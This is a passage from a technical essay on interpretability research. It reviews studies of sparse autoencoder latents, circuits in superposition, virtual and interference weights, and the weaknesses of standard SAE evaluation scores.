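Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured how evenly sets of directions fill their space. They tested 40 released matrices, 24 from SAEs and 16 from the MLP layers of a language model, and all 40 were less even than the same number of random directions. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of a model were almost perfectly even in all ten layers they compared, so the unevenness in the SAEs reflects something the model learned, not just SAE training. But this is weak evidence for circuit subspaces, because a dictionary can have strong clusters and still score as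 perfectly even if each circuit has the same number of latents, well spread within its subspace.

### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that few circuits are active at once, that they use random sets of neurons, and that each has one result.

If 400 circuits were active instead of 20, each would share about one of its ten neurons with another active circuit. The activation vector would no longer split cleanly into circuits, and latents could describe mixtures of them. Circuits that are usually active together are a problem even when few circuits are active. The SAE loss is the same for two circuits that are always active together as for one circuit with twenty neurons, and combining the two in one latent lowers the penalty, as it does for coloured shapes.

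Training may also place circuits non-randomly. *Rotations in superposition* speculates about how a model could store both "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The two facts lead to the same answer, so the model could use one set of neurons for both. The cluster would then correspond to the answer, and the label "Paris" on a latent might accurately describe the variable as well as the subject.

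A network can also spread every computation over all its neurons. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with 1,000 neurons to compute the logical AND of every pair among 100 on/off inputs, with three inputs on at a time. Every neuron contributed to all 4,950 results. Each neuron's input weights took only two values, typically around 0.1 and −0.25, with no apparent pattern in which inputs got which value. Any pair of inputs therefore divides the neurons into four groups: high weight on both inputs, low weight on both, high on only the first, and high on only the second. Adding the activity of the first two groups and subtracting that of the other two gives, up to noise and scale, 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. No AND has its own small set of neurons, so nothing would make latents cluster by neurons.

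It is unclear how far this result carries over to larger networks. Theoretical work on the same task constructs a network in which each neuron connects to only a fraction $\log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$ of the inputs, where $m$ is the number of inputs and $d$ the number of neurons. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons that fraction is 0.67, so even the "sparse" construction would be dense at this size. Reducing the fraction to a tenth would take about 45,000 neurons. Newgas's network also computes in a single layer and has no noise from earlier layers to filter out. In preliminary experiments by a researcher who worked on the 2025 correction, one-layer networks also had dense connections, but the connections became sparse when the inputs contained noise.

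The last assumption, one result per circuit, determines how much of the subspace goes unread. If later layers read three directions out of ten, a random latent has 30% of its squared length in the part they read. If they read all ten, there are no by-products. The latents could then still differ from the model variables, but only in the way that "blue square" differs from "blue" and "square".

### Whether training produces shared circuits

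A hand-built network shows that circuits can share neurons, but not whether training leads to sharing. Much of the debate about this concerns one toy model, which *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses to test a method for splitting up weights. The model gets 100 inputs, most of them zero, and has to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. A fixed random matrix embeds the inputs in 1,000 dimensions before the model's 50 neurons, and the transpose of that matrix produces the outputs after them. The residual connection is supposed to supply the $x_i$ terms, which leaves the 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions.

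The obvious solution is to compute 50 of the 100 functions perfectly and ignore the rest. An ignored function has a mean squared error of 1/6 when its input is active and uniform between −1 and 1, so the average over all the functions is 0.083. The trained network had a lower error and seemed to use several neurons for each function, which its designers took as a sign that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

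Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different source for the gain. The 100 random embedding directions are not quite perpendicular, so the residual connection returns each input with small amounts of the others mixed in. The neurons have to correct for this. Bhagat and colleagues show that the whole setup is equivalent to a plain one-layer network that learns

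$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Cx,$$

where the matrix $C$ contains the mixing. With $C$ set to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. With more mixing the loss went down, until the typical entry of $C$ reached about 0.03. A network that had trained with mixing fell back to the obvious solution as soon as it continued training without it. The neurons' weights also lay mostly in the 50 dimensions where $C$ is strongest.

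This is good evidence that the gain depends on the mixing, but much weaker evidence about how the network uses it. Bhagat and colleagues built a network by hand from $C$ alone. It showed the same pattern of losses but didn't match the trained network's loss. Shi and colleagues add that the curves come from single training runs without error bars.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing, and changed the loss. Training on squared error again gave the obvious solution, but training on the fourth power of the error (the L4 loss) gave a network that computed all 100 functions about equally well. The best solution without shared neurons had 26 times that network's loss. A higher exponent favors spreading the error across functions. Errors of 0 and 1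 on two functions have nearly the same sum of squares as errors of 0.7 on both (1 and 0.98), but the fourth powers sum to 1 and 0.48. Every exponent they tried from 2.5 to 8 led to shared neurons.

The resulting network closely resembles the theoretical constructions. Each function uses five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron serves ten to twelve functions. To check that these sets of neurons identify the functions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations produced by one function's input and moved them onto another function's neurons. The second function's output was then the strongest for every pair they could test. Borobia and colleagues found the same dependence on the loss in 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons. Under the best linear readout, networks trained on squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum cross-talk possible for their number of functions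 and neurons, while those trained on the fourth power of the error had almost exactly the minimum.

So training can produce sparse, shared sets of neurons, at least with a suitable loss. But this toy model does not test whether sharing leads to artefacts. Each of its functions is a ReLU, so for positive inputs a function's five to seven neurons rise together in fixed proportions. The circuit then uses one direction instead of six, and the output weights read nearly the same direction. An SAE that found this direction would have found a model variable. Negative inputs do produce a faint pattern on the function's other neurons as a by-product, because the weights there are slightly below zero. A test would need functions such as $x^2$, which take several neurons with different thresholds, in a layer where the functions share neurons.

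Training can also produce a network in which only some neurons use a shared code. *Computation in superposition* describes a network with six neurons that learned to recognise the names of eight athletes. Some neurons each responded to several valid names and raised the "famous" output, as in a shared code. Others worked in pairs. Each first name added a number, the matching last name subtracted the same number, and anything left over lowered that output. Two such neurons can memorise any number of names without superposition, as long as no first or last name occurs twice.

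### The gap between toy networks and language models

Neither Chughtai and Bushnaq nor the toy-model studies show that a language model's MLP layers contain small circuits with one result each, or that SAE latents cluster in those circuits' subspaces. Finding a function in the activations with a trained probe would not establish that such circuits exist. Shi and colleagues point to a proof that a linear readout can recover the AND of every pair of inputs from suitable random one-layer networks, even though these networks are untrained and nothing uses the results.

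The 40,000-neuron example is a poor match for the activity of real neurons. With 20 active circuits, at most 200 neurons are on, or 0.5% of the layer, whereas about 20% of GPT-2's MLP neurons are active at a time. Reaching 20% with ten-neuron circuits would take at least 800 active circuits, and only about one in seven of them would share no neurons with another active circuit. This does not rule out sparse circuits, because a neuron can be on without its circuit doing anything. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ stays flat above 1, where both neurons are on, and blocks small amounts of noise there just as well as a neuron that is off. But the mismatch does mean that the clean split into separate pieces is only an assumption about language models.

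Real layers may also compute fewer functions than the example supposes. Bushnaq writes in *Rotations in superposition* that, in very early results on models like GPT-2 Small, a layer rarely seems to have more rank-one circuit pieces (which each read one direction and write one) than it has neurons. By that measure, 80,000 functions would be unrealistically many for 40,000 neurons. The reason for clustering would remain, because it requires only that a circuit spread one result over several neurons. With 4,000 circuits of ten neurons each and no shared neurons, the clusters would be cleaner, and each would have nine unread directions. The argument would fail if most circuits used a single neuron, or if later layers read as many results from a circuit as it has neurons.

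## Why the next layer's use of the latents looks complicated

Latents that gather in circuit subspaces can each have a sensible label, so the labels don't reveal the problem. In *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, Chughtai and Bushnaq expect it to appear when someone traces how the latents affect the next layer and finds very complicated interactions. They don't derive this, but it follows from the algebra of a shared readout direction. The interactions can also look complicated for other reasons, some of which apply even when every latent is a model variable.

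### Virtual weights

To trace a latent's effect, one multiplies the weights that lie between the latent and some later unit. The unit may be a neuron, a latent in a later dictionary, or the output score (logit) for a particular token. Suppose that the latent has direction $d_i$ in the space of a layer's neurons, that $W_{out}$ contains the layer's output weights, and that the later unit reads the residual stream with input weights $r_u$. The latent's virtual weight on the unit is

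$$V_{ui} = r_u \cdot (W_{out}\, d_i)$$

Latent $i$ adds $V_{ui} f_i(x)$ to the input of later unit $u$, where $f_i(x)$ is the latent's coefficient on input $x$. The matrix $V$ equals $R\,W_{out}D$, where the rows of $R$ are the later units' input weights and the columns of $D$ are the latents' directions. For latents in the residual stream, $V = RD$.

The table covers only the direct path. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this path from effects that attention carries to other tokens and from effects that pass through other latents. Attention paths have virtual weights too, but their effect also depends on where the heads attend on a given input.

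Even the direct table can be very large. If the layer with 40,000 neurons had 320,000 latents and fed another layer of the same size, the table would have 12.8 billion entries. The two weight matrices used to compute it have only 800 million, so training can't adjust the table's entries independently.

### One variable, many edges

Suppose a circuit writes its result, $w \cdot a$, along a single direction $e$ in the residual stream. For a latent in the circuit's subspace, and leaving aside other circuits on the same neurons, $W_{out}d_i$ equals $(w \cdot d_i)\,e$. The virtual weight then splits into two factors:

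$$V_{ui} = (r_u \cdot e)\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

One factor depends only on the later unit and the other only on the latent. In the four-neuron network for $x^2$, the latents' factors are 1, 1, 1.79 and 1.79. Three later units that read $x^2$ with weights 0.5, −1 and 2 would have these virtual weights:

| Unit's weight on $x^2$ | $d_1$ | $d_{-1}$ | $d_2$ | $d_{-2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
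| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1.79 | −1.79 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.58 | 3.58 |

Each unit uses only one number, $x^2$, but the graph has twelve edges. With 100 later units, it would have 400. A graph with a node for $x^2$ would need only 104, with four into the node and 100 out of it. Someone relying on the labels would also have to explain why the latents labeled "$x$ is about 2" and "$x$ is about −2" always affect the same units by the same amount.

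Every row of the table is a multiple of the same row, so the block has rank one. More generally, the rank of a cluster's block is the number of directions that later units read, if the latents span those directions. If another unit read the signed value of $x$ from the direction $(1,-1,0,0)$, its row would be 1, −1, 0.89, −0.89, and the rank would rise to two. Combined latents such as "blue square" can also form a low-rank block. Ten colours and ten shapes give 100 such latents, but their block has a rank of at most 19 if later units read colour and shape separately.

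This pattern follows from the algebra, but there appears to be no published test for it in a dictionary's virtual weights. A test would need a comparison group, because the whole table's rank can't exceed the number of residual stream dimensions. A cluster of, say, 30 latents would count as evidence if its block had a much lower rank than the block of 30 random latents.

The closest published method is the Local Interaction Basis, the gradient method from 2024, but Bushnaq and colleagues use it instead of learning sparse latents, not to check latents already learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) studies low-rank groups of latents, but "rank" there refers to the latents' own directions. In its synthetic data, SAEs trained from different random starts learned different individual latents for such a group, but the subspaces those latents spanned were more similar across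 runs than chance would predict.

Some evidence suggests that language models' dictionaries split single variables. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve, only latents that were each active on some of them. They often had to group latents with similar roles into "supernodes" by hand before a graph made sense. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) automates part of this by grouping latents that are repeatedly put in the same supernode. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two latents that are active around different determiners (words like "the") but have similar effects under intervention. These cases fit the rank-one account, but they would also fit a network with several similar variables, and nobody seems to have checked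 whether the latents' outgoing weights are proportional.

### Interference weights

A perfect dictionary would still have confusing virtual weights. In the earlier example, two on/off quantities share one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ is meant to recover $f_1$. The virtual weight from $f_1$ to that output is 1, as it should be. The virtual weight from $f_2$ is −1, just as large, even though the output isn't supposed to depend on $f_2$. The ReLU removes the contribution of $f_2$ when only $f_2$ is on, but when both are on, that contribution makes the output wrong. A weight like this, which exists only because the two quantities share a dimension, is called an interference weight.

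In the 40,000-neuron layer, even an ideal latent would have many small virtual weights on units that read other circuits. Suppose that each of the layer's 80,000 circuits has ten output weights of size 1 and writes its result along a random direction of length one, and that one later unit reads each result. The ideal latent for a circuit is its readout direction. That latent has a virtual weight of 3.2 on the unit that reads its circuit, about 0.32 on the readers of the 200 circuits that share a neuron with it, and typically about 0.05 on every other reader, because 80,000 directions overlap in 10,000 dimensions. The squares of those smallest weights add up to about 24 times the square of the 3.2 weight, but the small weights do little harm as long as few circuits are active. With 20 active, they would typically add up to 0.25 at a unit whose own circuit is off, which a modest threshold removes.

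Interference also hides the rank-one pattern. A latent that lies on a single neuron passes on a share of all 20 results that the neuron helps to compute, and the other latents in its cluster pass on different results. So the columns are proportional only among the units that read this circuit. Anyone looking for the pattern would have to remove the interference weights first.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied these weights in small networks where they knew the right weights. They considered two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed virtual weight and the weight that an ideal network without superposition would have. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss.

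The first network Olah and colleagues built passes 100 quantities, each nonzero 2% of the time, through 20 dimensions and is trained to recover them. When they trained it twice from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights were unrelated across the two runs. Their second network passes 128 quantities through 16 dimensions and has to compute a random sparse function of them, so 4,096 parameters produce 16,384 virtual weights. Its useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them. They had seen such an overlap in the weights of a real latent, one that Bricken and colleagues found for base64 text. Olah and colleagues did not find a setting in which the whole pattern remained after training to convergence, and they call the note very preliminary.

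In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* used the same kind of toy model with 128 quantities to test a method that ranks weights by their joint importance. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the full network. This is a stronger result than one from removing weights one at a time, because single removals can't show how the effects combine.

Testing every weight this way is too expensive for large models, so Ameisen and colleagues use a cheaper correction. They multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two latents are active together:

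$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of the earlier and the later latent. One latent in an 18-layer research model promotes names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to latents with no clear relation to games. After the correction, many more of the top connections made sense, and the ones that already made sense, such as one with a latent for ultimate frisbee, stayed near the top.

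Ameisen and colleagues also sampled 1,000 latents and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the most extreme positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, many connected latents that were never active together. They treat this as suggestive, since a larger sample might include cases where these latents are active together. When one latent keeps another from activating, the correction will discard a weight that matters, because the two will seldom be active together.

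### A one-layer transformer with 331 million virtual weights

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured interference in a one-layer network trained on ordinary text and code. The network has a residual stream of 256 dimensions, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and multiplied out the weights between tokens, positions, latents and output scores, which gave about 331 million virtual weights. These weights, together with a term for the transcoder's error, reproduce the original network exactly.

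In one of their examples, the tokenizer splits the word ACETYLCHOLINE so that the last token is "E" and the one before it is "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" straight to the output scores raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. If training could have set this weight independently, nothing in the data would have made it large. But each virtual weight is a product of matrices that all the other tokens use too, and no change to the original parameters removes just one of these weights.

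Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Its *effectiveness* is the size of its effect on the output probabilities. For a weight $w$ onto the output score of token $j$, this is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to token $j$. A large weight has almost no effectiveness if its target is never plausible when its source is active, because $p_j$ is then close to zero. Its *helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when one removes it:

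$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big]$$

The last term counts only when $j$ is the correct next token $t$, and "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The logarithm is negative for any positive $w$, so removing the weight lowers the loss a little each time "IN" occurs. The weight's effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the strongest weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second.

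The largest weights are sometimes helpful. Those of a latent for Chinese text, for example, point to pieces of Chinese characters and are helpful. But the largest weights of a latent for word endings in French and other European languages point to Arabic script, and these are ineffective or harmful. A weight's effectiveness is a better guide than its size to whether it is helpful, but an imperfect one. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, while those in the middle of the effectiveness range were a mix of helpful and harmful.

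Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of the weights raised the loss on new text by 0.0107 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.0702 nats and lowered that probability by about 7%.

So most virtual weights contribute very little. But 15% of 331 million is still about 50 million, or 17 times as many numbers as the original network has. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half had positive average helpfulness, but a small fraction had most of the useful effect. Only 2.4% of the weights are needed to provide 90% of the helpful weights' combined helpfulness, and 13.6% to provide 99%.

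Interference therefore accounts for only part of the clutter, even in a network this small. Turner and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from the choice of units, because the model may sort tokens into languages or parts of speech and compute with those categories. If 300 tokens that end French words all raised the scores of 300 tokens that can follow them, the table would have 90,000 helpful weights, and a single variable for French would replace them with 600. This would be the same rank-one pattern, with tokens in place of latents. Tokens are real inputs, so a low-rank block doesn't always mean that the units are artefacts.

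### Effects that change with the input

A virtual weight describes only a latent's effect on a later unit's input, and the unit's response also depends on its other inputs. Suppose a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x^2 + y - 5)$, where $y$ is some other variable. At $x = 2$, deleting $d_2$ lowers $x^2$ from 4 to 0. The virtual weight is the same whatever the value of $y$, but the neuron's output doesn't change if $y = 0$, falls by 2 if $y = 3$, and falls by 4 if $y = 5$.

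For small changes, the Jacobian captures this dependence as the matrix of derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, taken at one particular input. In a ReLU layer, it is the sum of the outer products of each active neuron's output and input weights, so it changes whenever a neuron switches on or off. Even a latent that corresponds exactly to a model variable can therefore have a large effect in one sentence and none in another.

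Latents that split one variable have more regular effects than this. As long as later layers depend on the four neurons only through $x^2$, the chain rule makes each latent's effect the same derivative times a constant specific to that latent. The effects therefore stay in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1.79 : 1.79 even as the derivative changes with the input. This holds through any number of later layers, so one could look for the ratio in the final output as well as in the next layer.

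Olah (2025) makes a related prediction for layers with superposition in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*. Singular values are the strengths of the separate input–output patterns that make up a matrix. If one active quantity is spread over ten neurons, he expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value for that quantity and nine small ones for other things the ten neurons help represent. He presents this as a naive expectation and does not measure it.

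How much the nonlinearity matters seems to depend on how many layers one crosses. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined how latents after an MLP layer respond to latents before it. Nearly all the responses were either linear or flat up to a threshold and linear above it, and the Jacobian predicted the effects of large changes almost perfectly. But these dictionaries were trained with an objective that rewards sparse Jacobians, so the responses in ordinary SAEs may be less simple.

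In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) deleted individual latents in Google's Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and compared the resulting changes in the model's final output scores. Few latents changed the scores in one consistent direction. Latents linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects that stayed within a few directions, while latents linked to copying or applying a rule from the prompt mostly had scattered effects. That scatter is expected, because a latent that helps the model copy a word has to raise a different word's score each time, even if it matches a model variable perfectly.

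### Computation that is dense in any basis

The remaining possibility is that the network really does use many interactions, and no choice of variables would make them few. A computation that dense would have no short description. Newgas's network does have one, because it computes the AND of every pair of inputs, even though it is dense in terms of its neurons, each of which contributes to all 4,950 logical ANDs.

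In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for small subgraphs that reproduce the predictions of ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the most likely next token. With 1%, the subgraph recovered 40% to 60% of the probability that the full model spreads over possible tokens. Recovering more took around ten times as many edges, each of which added very little. This looks like a sparse core with a dense remainder, much like the distribution of helpfulness in the one-layer transformer.

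The numbers don't apply directly to latents. Kervadec and colleagues count a whole MLP layer's contribution at one token as a single edge, so a dense computation inside an MLP would not appear in their results. They also build each subgraph greedily, and a smaller subgraph might work equally well. When Bushnaq and colleagues tried their gradient-based variables on small language models, the interactions stayed relatively dense, but that could mean either that the computation is dense or that the method chose the wrong variables. Nobody can show that the computation is dense by trying one basis after another, because the interactions might be sparse in the next one.

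### Telling the causes apart

The causes differ in what a researcher would observe:

| Cause of the clutter | In the weights or derivatives | When one intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Several latents share one variable | The latents' effects on later units keep fixed ratios, so their block has low rank | Inputs with the same value of the variable are interchangeable for later layers |
| Interference | Large weights join latents that are seldom active together, or lead to implausible outputs, and they differ between training runs | Removing the weights leaves the loss unchanged or lowers it |
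| Nonlinear later layers | The virtual weights may be few and clear, but the Jacobian changes with the input | A latent's effect depends on what else is active |
| Dense computation | Many helpful weights remain, in blocks of high rank | Removing a large share raises the loss in every basis so far tried |

A real layer could have all of these at once, and one can hide another, as interference hides low-rank structure. The table suggests removing ineffective weights first, then looking for low-rank blocks in what remains, and attributing to density only whatever complexity is left after that.

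### Whether a complicated picture is a wrong one

Complicated connections are poor evidence that the latents are artefacts, because a perfect dictionary can produce them too. Simple connections are no better evidence that the latents are not artefacts. In the two-neuron network for "exactly one of $p$ and $q$ is true", the "both true" latent is an artefact even though all its virtual weights are zero.

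Olah divides the usual criticisms of sparse dictionaries into those about *mechanistic faithfulness*, whether the dictionary captures the mechanism the network actually uses, and those about *simplicity*, whether it captures that mechanism in the cleanest way. He considers faithfulness the more serious concern and says that a lack of simplicity makes the network harder to understand. He thinks faithfulness became a problem mainly with transcoders, which imitate a computation and can produce the right outputs through a different mechanism from the network's. An SAE only provides a basis for the activations. He argues that if its latents have clear meanings and account for the activations, the network's computation may be hard to follow in that basis, "but you won't be misled."

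Sometimes the only problem seems to be that the latents give a complicated description. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line of text as a position on a curve. A dictionary splits this curve into a family of latents for different stretches. Later layers use the position, so the latents describe something real, though clumsily.

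The $x^2$ network is harder to classify. Olah's claim is correct about what the activations contain, but most people study a layer's activations to learn what the network does with them, and for that purpose the labels are misleading about the sign of $x$. Olah says that many concerns fall into both groups to some extent.

A commenter on *activation space interpretability may be doomed* went further than Olah and argued that a different breakdown of the right features can be an advantage, because people may want to study a computation at several levels of detail. The commenter also argued that if an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle" where the network uses "red", adding the two latents' effects gives the effect of "red". This is correct, because each combined latent has a coefficient of $\sqrt{2}$ and a virtual weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$ on a unit that reads red, so the unit receives 1 from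 whichever latent is active, as it would from a separate latent for red. The commenter added that a network doesn't compute with human concepts anyway, and that a good translation into such concepts would already be a great achievement.

Chughtai and Bushnaq gave the same answer as for $x^2$, that this defence would also apply to the raw neurons. They added that piecing together the model's features from later computation "is the whole job of a decomposition". They don't think SAEs always find combinations. If three colours and three shapes were present at once, the combined dictionary would need nine active latents and the separate one six, so a well-tuned SAE would learn the separate latents. But the network might still use the combinations. They agreed with another commenter that none of this is conclusive, and said this was why the title includes "may be".

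The comparison with neurons is fair in principle but understates how well latents do in practice. Shi and colleagues report a study of subject–verb agreement in a small language model, Pythia-70M, in which about 100 latents explained most of the behaviour, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. A description with a fifteenth as many parts is an improvement, even if some of the parts are artefacts. Shi and colleagues also point out that the circuits people interpreted in that study were smaller and had a faithfulness score of only 0.21.

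Part of the dispute is about definitions. Chughtai and Bushnaq define the model's features as those that give the simplest causal graph, so they take a needlessly complicated graph as a sign of the wrong features, while Olah takes it to mean extra work. In the one-layer transformer, tens of millions of weights are left to read after the easy removals. Latents for frost and heat are enough for a monitor that only has to detect whether a text is about temperature, even if they make the graph needlessly complicated.

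The choice of description matters more for predicting what a network will do. In the $x^2$ network, replacing the activations for 2 with those for −2 changes nothing downstream. Someone who multiplies out the weights can predict this from either the four latents or a single node for $x^2$. Someone who relies on the labels will predict it correctly only from the single node.

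## Why top-activating examples and standard scores miss the mismatch

Researchers commonly judge a dictionary by four scores: explained variance, automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Artefacts can do well on all four. The first three scores depend only on the activations and the text that produced them. Causal editing measures effects on the model's output, but for a set of latents at a time.

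### What the scores measure

Explained variance is the share of the activations' variation that the dictionary rebuilds:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

Explained variance is 1 when the dictionary reconstructs the activations perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always guessing the average activation. The dictionary for the four-neuron $x^2$ network scores 1, although none of its latents is the readout direction.

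Automated interpretability scores, such as those from the pipeline by Paulo and colleagues, test a latent's label. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) write each label from up to 15 top-activating passages. They then score it by how accurately GPT-4o-mini can use it to pick out the passages that activate the latent from a set of 100, half of which do. In the earlier example of a circuit that turns temperature into discomfort, the label "freezing weather" would pass this test easily.

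Top-activating examples also don't show that frost and heat lead to the same output, a fact that would reveal the mismatch. The frost latent's examples are all about frost and the heat latent's are all about heat, so someone reading either set never sees the two together.

Sparse probing measures whether one or a few latents can predict a human concept such as positive sentiment. Researchers pick the latent whose average coefficient differs most between texts with and without the concept, then train a linear classifier on it. In the $x^2$ network, $d_2$ is active exactly when $x$ is above 1, so it predicts "$x$ is above 1" perfectly, even though the layer's output takes the same values for inputs above 1 as for inputs below $-1$.

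Korznikov and colleagues test causal editing with the RAVEL benchmark. In the sentence "Paris is in France", they replace some latents' coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a training procedure to choose which latents to swap. A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but keeps its answer for the language as French. In the 40,000-neuron layer, swapping all the latents of one circuit would change that circuit's result without affecting the others, even if no single latent was a model variable.

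### 3,200 known directions

Nobody has a list of the right latents for a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on synthetic activations. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them in varying amounts. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, to match the data. They then checked whether each true direction had a latent close to it.

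The four designs tested enforce sparsity in different ways. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK does this across a batch of inputs, so one input can have more active latents than another. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka SAEs are trained as nested dictionaries of increasing size.

When all 3,200 directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three directions. Korznikov and colleagues then varied the directions' frequencies over more than four orders of magnitude to imitate the long tail of rare latents in real dictionaries. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions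 and the others recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones.

A dictionary with many more directions than dimensions can reconstruct activations well even if its features don't match the network's computation. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically accounts for about 12% of its squared length. Choosing 20 directions one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over, would account for most of the vector's squared length.

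The test is severe, though, because with 20 directions active, around 50 inactive ones would typically have a larger dot product with the activation vector than an average active one does. An SAE's encoder chooses latents in a single step, so it would make many mistakes even with exactly the right latents. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with more structured correlations. With 20 active latents, TopK explained 90% of the variance, and its average best cosine with the true directions was 0.64. BatchTopK explained 80% and reached 0.32. The four designs ranked in the same order by explained variance as by recovery, so explained variance can help to compare dictionaries, even though a high value doesn't show that a dictionary has recovered the true directions.

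Recovering all 3,200 directions would still not show whether an SAE's features match a network's computation, because these vectors did not come from a network and no later layer uses them. The SAE would have found features of the activations, in Chughtai and Bushnaq's sense.

### Dictionaries with random parts

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues asked how well a dictionary scores when training can't change some of its parts. Next to each ordinary SAE they trained three restricted versions:

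- A *frozen decoder* keeps its random directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A *frozen encoder* keeps its random input weights, so chance largely decides which text activates each latent. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* also starts with random directions, but they may move as long as each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its start.

The main experiments trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens of text. The restricted versions came close to the ordinary SAE on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. Its second column is the share of each decoder direction's squared length that training can choose freely.

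| Version | Free share | Explained variance | Probing (one latent) | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 100% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.8 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.9 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Soft-frozen, cosine at least 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random | 0% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
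| Frozen decoder, random with the activations' covariance | 0% | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 100% | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single restricted version matched the ordinary SAE on every measure. A frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but did badly on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 on editing but did worse on probing. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests with three random seeds, across two SAE designs and three model layers. Ordinary SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The baselines therefore do not fully match trained SAEs, but the gap on probing is small for a dictionary with random directions.

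The editing results from the other two layers, one in Gemma-2-2B and one in Llama-3-8B, are inconclusive. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. In these layers every version, including the ordinary SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.53.

A latent that is a model variable should pass these tests, but an artefact can pass them too, so passing is only weak evidence that a latent is a model variable. This doesn't show that most latents are artefacts, and Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs.

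### How random is a cosine of 0.8?

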